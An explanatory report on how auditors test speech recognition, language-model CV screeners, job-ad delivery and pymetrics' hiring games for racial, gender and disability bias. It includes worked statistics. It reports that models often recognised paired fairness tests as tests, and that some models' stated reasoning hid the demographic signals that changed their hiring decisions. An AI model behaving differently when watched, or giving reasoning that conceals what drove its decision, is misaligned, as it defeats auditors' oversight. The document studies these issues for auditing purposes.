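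Vendors' default settings add to the problem. At the time of the study, Amazon's service kept fillers and fragments, most of the others dropped fragments, and Whisper sometimes deleted repeated words. An auditor who does not correct for these differences is partly measuring transcription style. Mei and colleagues suggest asking the speakers themselves which style they prefer. All six members of a Boston aphasia group who answered the question chose the most heavily cleaned version, because it came closest to what they had meant to say. Six people are too few to settle a standard, and a clinician following a patient's recovery might want a verbatim transcript.

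An audit can also mislead by treating a broad group as if everyone in it spoke alike. The average error rate was 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to get words out, 13% for those with fluent aphasia, and 7% for the control group. By clinical type, the rates ranged from 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form, to 30.5% for global aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six systems on anomic aphasia but last on global aphasia, though only 12 people had the global type. Long pauses also raised the error rate, so an audit that ignores them may attribute errors to a diagnosis when the pauses caused them.

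The last mistake is relying on word error rate alone, because it treats all errors as equally serious. If someone says "the metrics", the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" both score 50%, but only the first keeps the meaning. Another paper called *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) found that measures based on meaning revealed biases between groups of speakers that word error rate had missed.

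### Text that nobody said

The most serious errors that word error rate can hide are invented sentences, called hallucinations. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues looked for them in 13,140 short segments from AphasiaBank, which they ran through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so they checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said.

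The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. In one recording the speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added sentences about a "terror knife" and the killing of "a number of people". The researchers judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful because they described violence, made up facts about people or their health, or imitated an authority, for example by referring readers to a website. The count is probably too low, since the method missed any invented text that was identical in both transcriptions of a segment. When the researchers ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, far fewer produced invented text.

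Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for the control group. The likely reason is that, on average, 41% of the length of their recordings contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper seems prone to fill such gaps. After the researchers adjusted for pauses and the number of words, the effect of aphasia was not statistically significant. The later audit by Mei and colleagues found 56 recordings with invented text, 53 of them from people with aphasia. In that audit the effect remained significant after similar adjustments, so pauses may not be the whole explanation.

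An invented sentence in one transcript out of a hundred barely changes the average error rate, but it can do harm in a medical record. Mei and colleagues cite an Associated Press report that doctors had used Nabla, a note-taking tool built on Whisper, for more than 7 million visits.

In the 2024 study, none of the 187 segments led Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft or Rev AI to invent comparable text, and the researchers called the problem specific to OpenAI. The test favoured these rivals because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and another service might have failed on different ones. More recent work shows that other systems can also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) played noise without speech to three newer systems, Qwen3-ASR, FunASR and Seed-ASR, which produced text for 25% to 29% of the files. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden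 Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 87% for Whisper's large-v3 model on a different collection of non-speech audio. Both papers tested remedies on deliberately difficult material, so their figures don't indicate how often these systems invent text in ordinary conversation.

### Tests of newer systems

Newer systems make fewer errors overall, but *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that accent gaps did not reliably narrow across 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025.

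*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine models and found that all of them had their highest error rate for Black speakers. For Whisper large-v3, the difference from white speakers was small (10.3% against 9.4%) and could be due to chance. The older model Wav2Vec2 was the most equal of the nine by the ratio of error rates between its worst-served and best-served ethnic groups (1.58), but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%, about 15 percentage points higher than for the best-served group. The paper calls this combination of a low ratio and high error rates "low-accuracy parity".

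Some products now answer spoken questions without giving the user a transcript, so auditors cannot calculate a word error rate. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) instead measured how often such products wrongly answered comprehension questions read by synthetic voices. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 got 6.2% of answers wrong for General American voices and 11.9% for Mandarin-accented ones. Synthetic voices let the researchers keep the wording the same, but a synthetic accent may not cause the same errors as a real one.

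### Scores from different recordings

A vendor's score depends heavily on the kind of speech the auditor recorded. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current system gets about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud and 5% to 12% when they speak spontaneously. In the 2026 dictation test, Zoom's product had an error rate of 7.4% on quiet English and GPT-Live had 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7%, while GPT-Live's rose only to 8.8%.

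Conversations at work are harder still. *Decoding disparities* (2024), by Zolnoori and colleagues, tested Amazon's general service on visits by home-care nurses and measured an average word error rate of 59%. Much of the trouble came from short remarks in fast exchanges, where the service often attributed correct words to the wrong person and the study counted them as errors. A review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026), gives the median rates by race. Amazon's results from four studies show how far apart such figures can be:

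| Recordings | Groups | Amazon's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short identical phrases (Koenecke and colleagues) | White / Black | 8% / 18% |
| Words in a fixed sentence (Scott and colleagues) | White / Black | 7% / 9% |
| Stories and picture descriptions (Mei and colleagues) | Control / aphasia | 8% / 16% |
| Home-care visits (*Decoding disparities*) | White / Black | 33% / 50% (medians) |

The studies in the table used different speakers, tasks, equipment and data-cleaning rules, so the differences between their results are not evidence that Amazon nearly closed its racial gap by 2022 and then reopened it.

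The averaging method also affects the error rate. If one recording has 5 errors in 100 words and another has 2 errors in 4 words, pooling the words gives 7 errors in 104, or 6.7%, while averaging the two recordings' rates gives 27.5%. In the aphasia audit, this choice alone changed Rev AI's error rate from 12% to 19%.

Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies, because all the services receive the same recordings and the auditor cleans every transcript by the same rules. These comparisons show that leading commercial services have made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, in several collections of recordings, and more for people with aphasia than for people without it. The speakers were mostly volunteers in language research, so the results don't provide an error rate for the general population. The auditors also didn't track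 whether anyone lost a job or received the wrong treatment because of a transcript.

The error gap between groups depends on which recordings are used. Amazon's error rate was 17 percentage points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers in the home-care visits, and 10 points higher on the identical phrases. The relative gap was larger on the phrases, where the error rate for Black speakers was more than twice that for white speakers, compared with about one and a half times in the visits. To find out whether a vendor has narrowed its gap, an auditor therefore has to send the original recordings again and clean the transcripts in the same way.

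## Paired experiments on hiring tools, job adverts and language models

Hiring decisions have no set of correct answers to check against, so auditors often study them with paired experiments, which researchers have also used to test landlords. Auditors submit applications that differ in one detail, usually the name, and compare the responses. If nothing else differs, a consistent gap in responses must come from that detail. Economists have long run such experiments by sending fictitious applications to real employers.

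### The field experiment on large US employers

In the largest study of this kind, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large US companies. They chose up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications over several days. One applicant in each pair, chosen at random, had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of the people with that name were of one race.

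The two CVs in a pair differed in more than the name. The researchers drew schools, past jobs and other details at random, so these differences averaged out over thousands of applications. An auditor of a language model can make a stricter comparison by submitting the same CV twice with only the name changed, because the model has no access to the previous request.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could say with high confidence that 23 companies discriminated. On average, employers contacted men and women equally often, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that reports a single average for a whole market, or for a group of AI models,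 can miss biases that cancel out.

Names can also signal income or education. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing first names within the same race and sex, and found no significant differences in contact rates. This suggests employers were reacting mainly to race and sex. The experiment covered only the first contact and could not detect discrimination at interview. Where an employer required a personality test, the researchers submitted passing answers, so the study can't show whether such tests treat groups differently.

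### The statistics of pairs

Suppose an auditor sends a screening tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. The results in this invented example are:

| | Black-named version accepted | Black-named version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version accepted | 200 | 40 |
| White-named version rejected | 20 | 740 |

In 940 pairs the tool treated both versions alike, so these pairs give no information about which name it favours. Only the other 60 count. A tool with no preference would split them about evenly, apart from chance. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other:

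*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20) / √60 ≈ 2.6

A *z* above about 2 or below about −2 meets the usual one-in-twenty cut-off for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a value as extreme as 2.6 about one time in a hundred.

Statistical significance does not measure the size of an effect, because with enough pairs even a trivial gap becomes significant. The white-named versions received 20 more acceptances in 1,000, a gap of 2 percentage points.

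Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had instead sent the tool two unrelated samples of 1,000 CVs, one with white names and one with Black names, acceptance rates of 24% and 22% would give a *z* of only about 1.1. Most of the variation in such samples comes from differences between CVs and between jobs, which pairing removes.

The formula is valid only if the pairs are independent. If several pairs answer the same job advert, features of that advert may affect all their results, so the auditor should treat each advert as one unit. Testing many groups and models also produces false positives. At the one-in-twenty cut-off, an auditor who makes 36 comparisons should expect about two significant results even if no bias exists, so careful auditors apply a stricter threshold.

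### Language models as CV screeners

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), an early audit of language models, found strong bias in the familiar direction. The two University of Washington researchers tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Software can use these models to rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The researchers put names on 554 real CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10% for each description. They then ran a separate test for each combination of model and occupation.

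White names did significantly better in 85.1% of these tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. In comparisons between Black and white men's names, the white men's names did better every time. These percentages are shares of tests, so they don't measure how large the disadvantage was or what proportion of Black applicants would lose out.

More recent studies mostly find smaller gaps, often in the opposite direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan, finance researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, adapted the employer experiment to 14 chat models. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to each candidate in 24,024 pairs for real US vacancies. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points (*z*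 of almost 14) is about the same as the gap among US employers.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing many models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for a small model from Meta's Llama family. The table gives results for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates.

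| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models after 2023. That is plausible, but the panel contains only one model from 2023, so the comparison between generations depends on that model. The prompts also gave only the employer, job title, location and date of each vacancy, whereas a real screening tool would normally use the full job description.

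### Why the studies disagree

The choice of names is part of the explanation. In the main experiment by Wilson and Caliskan, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. The researchers then repeated the test with white names that were only as common as the Black ones. This time Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%, so an auditor who reported only one test could have given either result, depending on the names used. The original set is closer to what an employer would receive, but the matched set better separates the effect of race from the effect of how common a name is in text.

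The task matters too, because bias in one kind of output doesn't predict bias in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in 12 versions that signalled different combinations of gender and ethnicity. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1% to 3%. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so these are not results for the newest systems. Gao's team had found that GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black names when it made yes-or-no decisions.

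The versions in the salary study also differed in more than the name. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. To separate the effect of gender from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues ran 300 CVs with the same adjectives and phrases in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. An employer might reasonably respond to such words, so the full gap does not measure the reaction to gender alone.

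Realistic detail in a prompt can create bias that a simpler test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed models not to discriminate and at first found almost no racial or gender gaps. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text about Meta, racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

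In this study the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Meta's page praised diversity, which might have encouraged this, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those passages. The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal was different, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the audit was not fully independent of one of the vendors. Every prompt also contained a warning against discrimination, so the results don't show how the models behave without one.

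A model may also behave differently when a test is easy to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. When asked to rank four copies of an application that differed only in names signalling race, the models always declared a tie. But they also declared a tie when the copies differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence that models hide racial preferences. In a separate session, the researchers showed the models the earlier requests and asked what they had been for. The models described requests with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

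The researchers therefore disguised other rankings by mixing applications of different quality. The models' responses then mentioned, unprompted, that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time. Across ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings, none of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference after correction. For hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was 0.2 points, with a plausible range of at most about half a point either way. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an advantage at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study.

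That null result is informative for hiring, where additional tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in earlier work on charitable aid. It is weaker evidence for rankings in lending and triage. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field and short prompts, so it doesn't contradict the finding that company details can lead models to show bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran also report a side experiment with reworded instructions, in which Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale. This happened because the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. On applications that carried both Black and white names, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Even an audit with thousands of requests can produce a misleading result if the groups being compared don't have the same CVs.

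Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that the results of applicant-ranking systems could shift as much after edits unrelated to demographics as after changes in demographic signals. An auditor should therefore include a control, such as a change of hobby or a swap between two names from the same group. A 3-point shift after a change of race is weak evidence of racial bias if an unrelated edit also moves results by 3 points.

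Together, these studies do not support a general claim that language models discriminate for or against Black applicants. In recent models, tests that vary only the applicant's name usually find small gaps or none, while more detailed prompts have produced much larger ones. A finding applies to the model, prompt and task tested, so auditors need to report all three.

### Dialect instead of names

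Companies know that auditors swap names, and may train their models to pass that test. Dialect is a less obvious signal of race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) borrowed a technique from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers who use different languages or dialects. They gave texts in African American English and standard American English to 12 versions of older language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up" and its counterpart "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked the models about the writer's character and likely occupation, and never mentioned race.

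The models associated African American English with less prestigious work. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs they linked to it most strongly, and psychologist, professor and economist were among those they linked to it least. When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more favourable descriptions. This contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain the results.

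Some of the texts were tweets, and strongly associating a tweet with a job differs from making a hiring decision. A newer study by Törnberg (2026) at the University of Amsterdam, *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, comes closer to such a decision. Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by asking them yes-or-no questions about short biographies with different names and short self-introductions in the two dialects.

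All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable when the biography had a Black name, by an average of 3 points, but less likely when the self-introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30 points. The dialect gap was statistically significant in 14 of the models. However, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with white names.

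Törnberg suggests that companies have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see and left others in place. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment can't show what the companies did in training. The size of the dialect gap is also uncertain, because it comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg constructed by applying features of the dialect systematically. Many applicants who speak African American English would write a job application in standard English, so a typical application might contain fewer of these features. Even so, an auditor who tested only names would have concluded that all 19 models favoured Black applicants.

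### Submitting the same application twice

An auditor can also run a stability test, changing only details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the result stays the same. If a tool gives the same applicant different scores, at least one must be wrong, and the auditor can tell this without knowing the right score.

*Humanless Resources?*, which the campaign group Privacy International published in July 2026, examined two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group created ten identical job listings and ten applicants with the same CV, and submitted each applicant to a different listing. It then submitted all ten applicants to one listing, and repeated the exercise for a second occupation. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected.

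Privacy International also found that both platforms scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than the group's human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. But the group had ChatGPT use the language of the job description, so the platforms may have been rewarding matching words. The test cannot separate that from a preference for AI writing, and it covered only two occupations. The finding on identical CVs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on judging which CV was better.

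An older academic audit, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), tested Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate an applicant's personality from a CV or social media profile. The team, mostly from New York University, used the materials of real job applicants. Both products gave substantially different profiles for a person's CV and LinkedIn page, although the vendors treated the two sources as interchangeable. Crystal often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

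The argument against such products holds whether or not personality predicts success at work. Psychologists distinguish reliability, how consistent a test's measurements are, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to. A reliable test can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that is always five kilos out, but an unreliable test cannot be very valid. If scores from two equivalent versions of a test correlate at 0.5, half of the variation in scores is random error. Under the standard theory, those scores cannot correlate with job performance, or anything else, at more than about 0.7, the square root of 0.5. Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook that sets a reliability of 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

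Auditors need to check the average difference between paired scores as well as their correlation. If a product scored every PDF exactly ten points lower than the same CV in plain text, the correlation would be perfect, but applicants who uploaded PDFs would be at a disadvantage.

Instability in a tool's scores also makes bias harder to detect in paired experiments. In the earlier example, 40 pairs favoured the white name and 20 the Black name. If random variation added 300 more pairs with different outcomes, split evenly, the totals would become 190 and 170, and *z* would fall from 2.6 to about 1.1, even though the bias was just as large. Sending some identical pairs first lets the auditor estimate how much noise to expect and how many pairs the main experiment needs.

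### Experiments with real job adverts

Bias can affect hiring before anyone applies. On Facebook or LinkedIn, an employer chooses a target audience, and the platform's algorithm then decides which members of it see the advert. To test that algorithm, auditors register as advertisers and pay to run adverts for real jobs. They can't see which individuals viewed an advert, so they rely on the summary reports that platforms give every advertiser.

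Facebook's reports broke down an advert's viewers by age, gender and location. LinkedIn's gave location, job title, industry and company, but not gender. An auditor can still estimate the gender split from location, because platforms let advertisers upload a list of people to target. Suppose the list contains only women from one county and only men from another. If 60% of the views come from the women's county, about 60% of the viewers are probably women. The auditor can then run the advert again with the counties swapped, in case people in one county use the site more.

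Earlier researchers had found that Facebook delivered adverts for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to skewed audiences even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced one. A skewed audience does not by itself prove discrimination, because US law allows adverts to favour applicants based on genuine qualifications. A platform could argue that its algorithm was selecting qualified people, and that more men than women had the right experience.

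In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) of the University of Southern California tested that defence by running pairs of adverts for jobs with similar requirements but different shares of men and women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where most are women. If qualified drivers were mostly men, both adverts should have skewed towards men by a similar amount. Both ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, so differences in who was online that day, or in other advertisers' bids for the same people, should also have affected them equally.

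For example, if women made up 55% of the Instacart advert's viewers but only 45% of the Domino's advert's, driving experience could not explain the 10-point difference. Imana and colleagues found a statistically significant difference of this kind on Facebook, in line with the companies' existing workforces. They found none on LinkedIn, but its delivery may still have been unfair, because the test could have missed a small difference and other jobs might have given a different result. Facebook's owner, Meta, has since changed how it delivers adverts.

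The comparison depends on finding two jobs that need the same qualifications. It also doesn't identify what causes a difference in who sees the adverts. An algorithm may have learned from past clicks that women respond more to Instacart, or it may have used other data linked to gender. Advertisers also influence the audience, because they can ask the platform to maximise either the number of people who see an advert or the number who act on it. If men and women respond at different rates, maximising responses can skew the audience without anyone intending it.

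### From a language model to a hiring product

Paired experiments provide the strongest causal evidence that an auditor with black-box access can get. Because the applications were the same, a vendor can't attribute a gap to one group being less qualified. The advert experiments and the stability tests have the further advantage of examining services that employers actually used.

Most of the language model studies sent requests directly to a model such as GPT-4o, using a prompt the researchers had written, rather than testing a hiring product. A product built on the same model might remove names before screening, use a different prompt, combine the model's score with fixed rules, or pass every application to a recruiter. Any of these could reduce or increase bias. The experiments with company descriptions show that adding a few paragraphs to the prompt can widen a gap from almost nothing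 to several points. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan noted that most commercial CV screening tools were closed to outside auditors, which helps explain why researchers test the underlying models instead.

Testing a language model on its own therefore can't show whether the products built on it are biased. But if the test finds bias, an employer has reason to ask the vendor for a test of the complete product. An auditor who can open an account as an employer, as Privacy International did, can run the paired experiment on the complete product, with realistic job descriptions and the default settings.

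Even a perfect experiment on the complete product would miss some forms of unfairness. If a tool rejected everyone with a two-year gap in employment, it would treat a man and a woman with identical CVs alike, so a paired test would find nothing. But the tool would still reject a larger share of women if such gaps are more common among them. Name swaps are also useless for assessments that never use the applicant's name, such as the online games of the vendor pymetrics. To find out how such tools affect different groups, auditors need the outcomes of real applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained these from pymetrics for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

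## Studying hiring decisions in the vendor's own records

The pymetrics records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by pymetrics' software. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenue above $5 billion. Bommasani and colleagues describe their study as the first to observe one vendor's hiring algorithms in use across many employers.

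### How the games become recommendations

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, as the study's co-author Sarah Bana explained to Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*.

For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the play of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and of random people from pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their play resembles that of the employees. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection. On average, 58.2% of applicants for a position received a recommendation. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, so the researchers assume that employers rarely looked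 at rejected applicants.

The models don't use race or sex as an input, but they can still produce racial disparities if groups tend to play the games differently. Bana guesses that this is the cause. She also suspects that the client's existing employees, whom the model learns to imitate, are often not very diverse. The study tested neither explanation.

### The data agreement

The paper's appendix reproduces the contract between pymetrics and the researchers' university. The company supplied anonymous applicant numbers, scores, occupation codes and the demographic details that applicants had given. It had 30 days to review each publication and could require the researchers to delete confidential company information, but it could not edit or veto the findings. It could also delay publication by up to 30 more days to file a patent. If the results were unfavourable, pymetrics had the right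 to start fixing the problem immediately and to have its efforts described in the publication.

The researchers were therefore free to publish what they found, but they still depended on the vendor for access to the data. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data without permission and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access expired on December 31, 2025, so anyone who wants to check the analysis will need a new agreement with Harver, which now owns pymetrics. Harver did not respond to Fortune's questions, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

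### Adverse impact, pooled and by position

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is 52.5 divided by 58.3, or 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold. The company's researchers had earlier published a pooled analysis that also found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny.

US guidelines, however, apply the test to each job separately. An invented example with two jobs shows why this matters:

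| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 (30%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs pooled | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 1.17 |

In the pooled figures, the tool appears to favour Black applicants, although it treats them equally for one job and much worse for the other. This happens because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, for which the tool recommends four applicants in five. Pooling can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

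To test whether a ratio below 0.8 is also statistically significant, let *s*₁ and *n*₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, *s*₂ and *n*₂ the same figures for the group of interest, and *p* the selection rate for the two groups combined. Then:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

For the finance job, *p* is 180 out of 400, or 0.45, and *z* is 0.20 divided by 0.057, or about 3.5. This is well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If only 30 white and 10 Black people had applied, and the tool had recommended 15 and 3 of them, the ratio would still be 0.6, but *z* would be only 1.1 and the gap could easily be due to chance.

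Bommasani and colleagues ran this test on every position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
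| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The researchers ran hundreds of tests, so they corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard than the usual one in twenty. In a set of 772 tests, for example, the 82nd strongest result counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than about once in 190 tries. The method is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged positions on average, or about four of the 82. The researchers add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, since a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

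The test is slightly too likely to find gaps because it compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and in a small sample the best result is partly luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction doesn't remove this effect, but the effect is unlikely to explain why 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and only four against white applicants.

Those four positions also help explain how pooling hid the problem. If many positions had strongly favoured Black applicants, more would have shown adverse impact against white applicants, so most of the masking probably came from the many positions with small gaps and from differences in where each group applied. Averages for whole occupations also hid most of the disparities. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions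 showed adverse impact after correction.

### How many applicants this affected

The 82 flagged positions were 10.6% of positions but received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all the applications that Black applicants submitted. The share of applications is much higher because the flagged positions were popular. Popular positions are also easier to flag, since a gap of the same size is more likely to be statistically significant in a larger sample.

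Several reports misstate these figures. Lichtenberg gives 10.6% as a share of all jobs in the data, but it is a share of the 772 jobs the researchers could test. Stanford HAI writes that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.7%.

The disparities were greater for some combinations of race and sex. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The equivalent figure for Black men was 35.4%. In the comparison by sex alone, only 17 positions showed adverse impact against women and one against men.

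If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. A recommendation only put an applicant in front of a recruiter, and the researchers had no data on interviews or hires, so we don't know how many people missed out on a job.

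### What the disparities can and cannot establish

Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, not proof that it broke the law. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that software toolkits often confuse the two, and lists pymetrics' own free testing program, Audit-AI, among the toolkits that cite the rule. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) says the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination. The Trump administration issued an executive order against disparate impact liability in 2025, so the legal consequences of a low ratio are now less certain.

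Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, so they couldn't say whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. They could find adverse impact without this information, but they would have needed it to judge whether the disparities were justified.

Race data was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers expect that they undercounted the people and positions affected as a result. The percentages could be too high or too low, since people who state their race may play the games differently from people who don't.

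The study also applies a US standard to worldwide hiring. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. Bana told Smith that some positions in earlier research were overseas and may have fallen outside US employment law. The same must be true of some positions in this study. The racial categories also come from the US government and may mean little to an applicant in India.

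Stanford HAI's claim that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. Showing an increase would require a comparison with what the same employers would have done without pymetrics, and Bana herself says the paper contains no causal evidence. In the 2022 experiment by Kline and colleagues on large US employers, the contact rate for Black names was 0.92 times the rate for white names, close to pymetrics' pooled figure of 0.90. Comparing these figures can't establish whether pymetrics increased bias, because the experiment's fictitious applicants were equally qualified by design and pymetrics' real applicants may not have been.

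The results come from one vendor, whose games differ from CV screening, and include no applications made after 2022. They are not evidence about the language models that many employers have adopted since then.

### Rejected everywhere

The researchers originally wanted to know whether employers who share a vendor reject the same people. The research plan in the data agreement focuses on this question, with comparisons between groups as an addition.

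Applicants reused their game results when they applied for another position that used pymetrics within 330 days. Different employers usually had different models, but 42 models served more than one company. Someone who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score from both, and so had one chance instead of two. This happened to few applicants. More often, similar models gave similar scores to the same game results.

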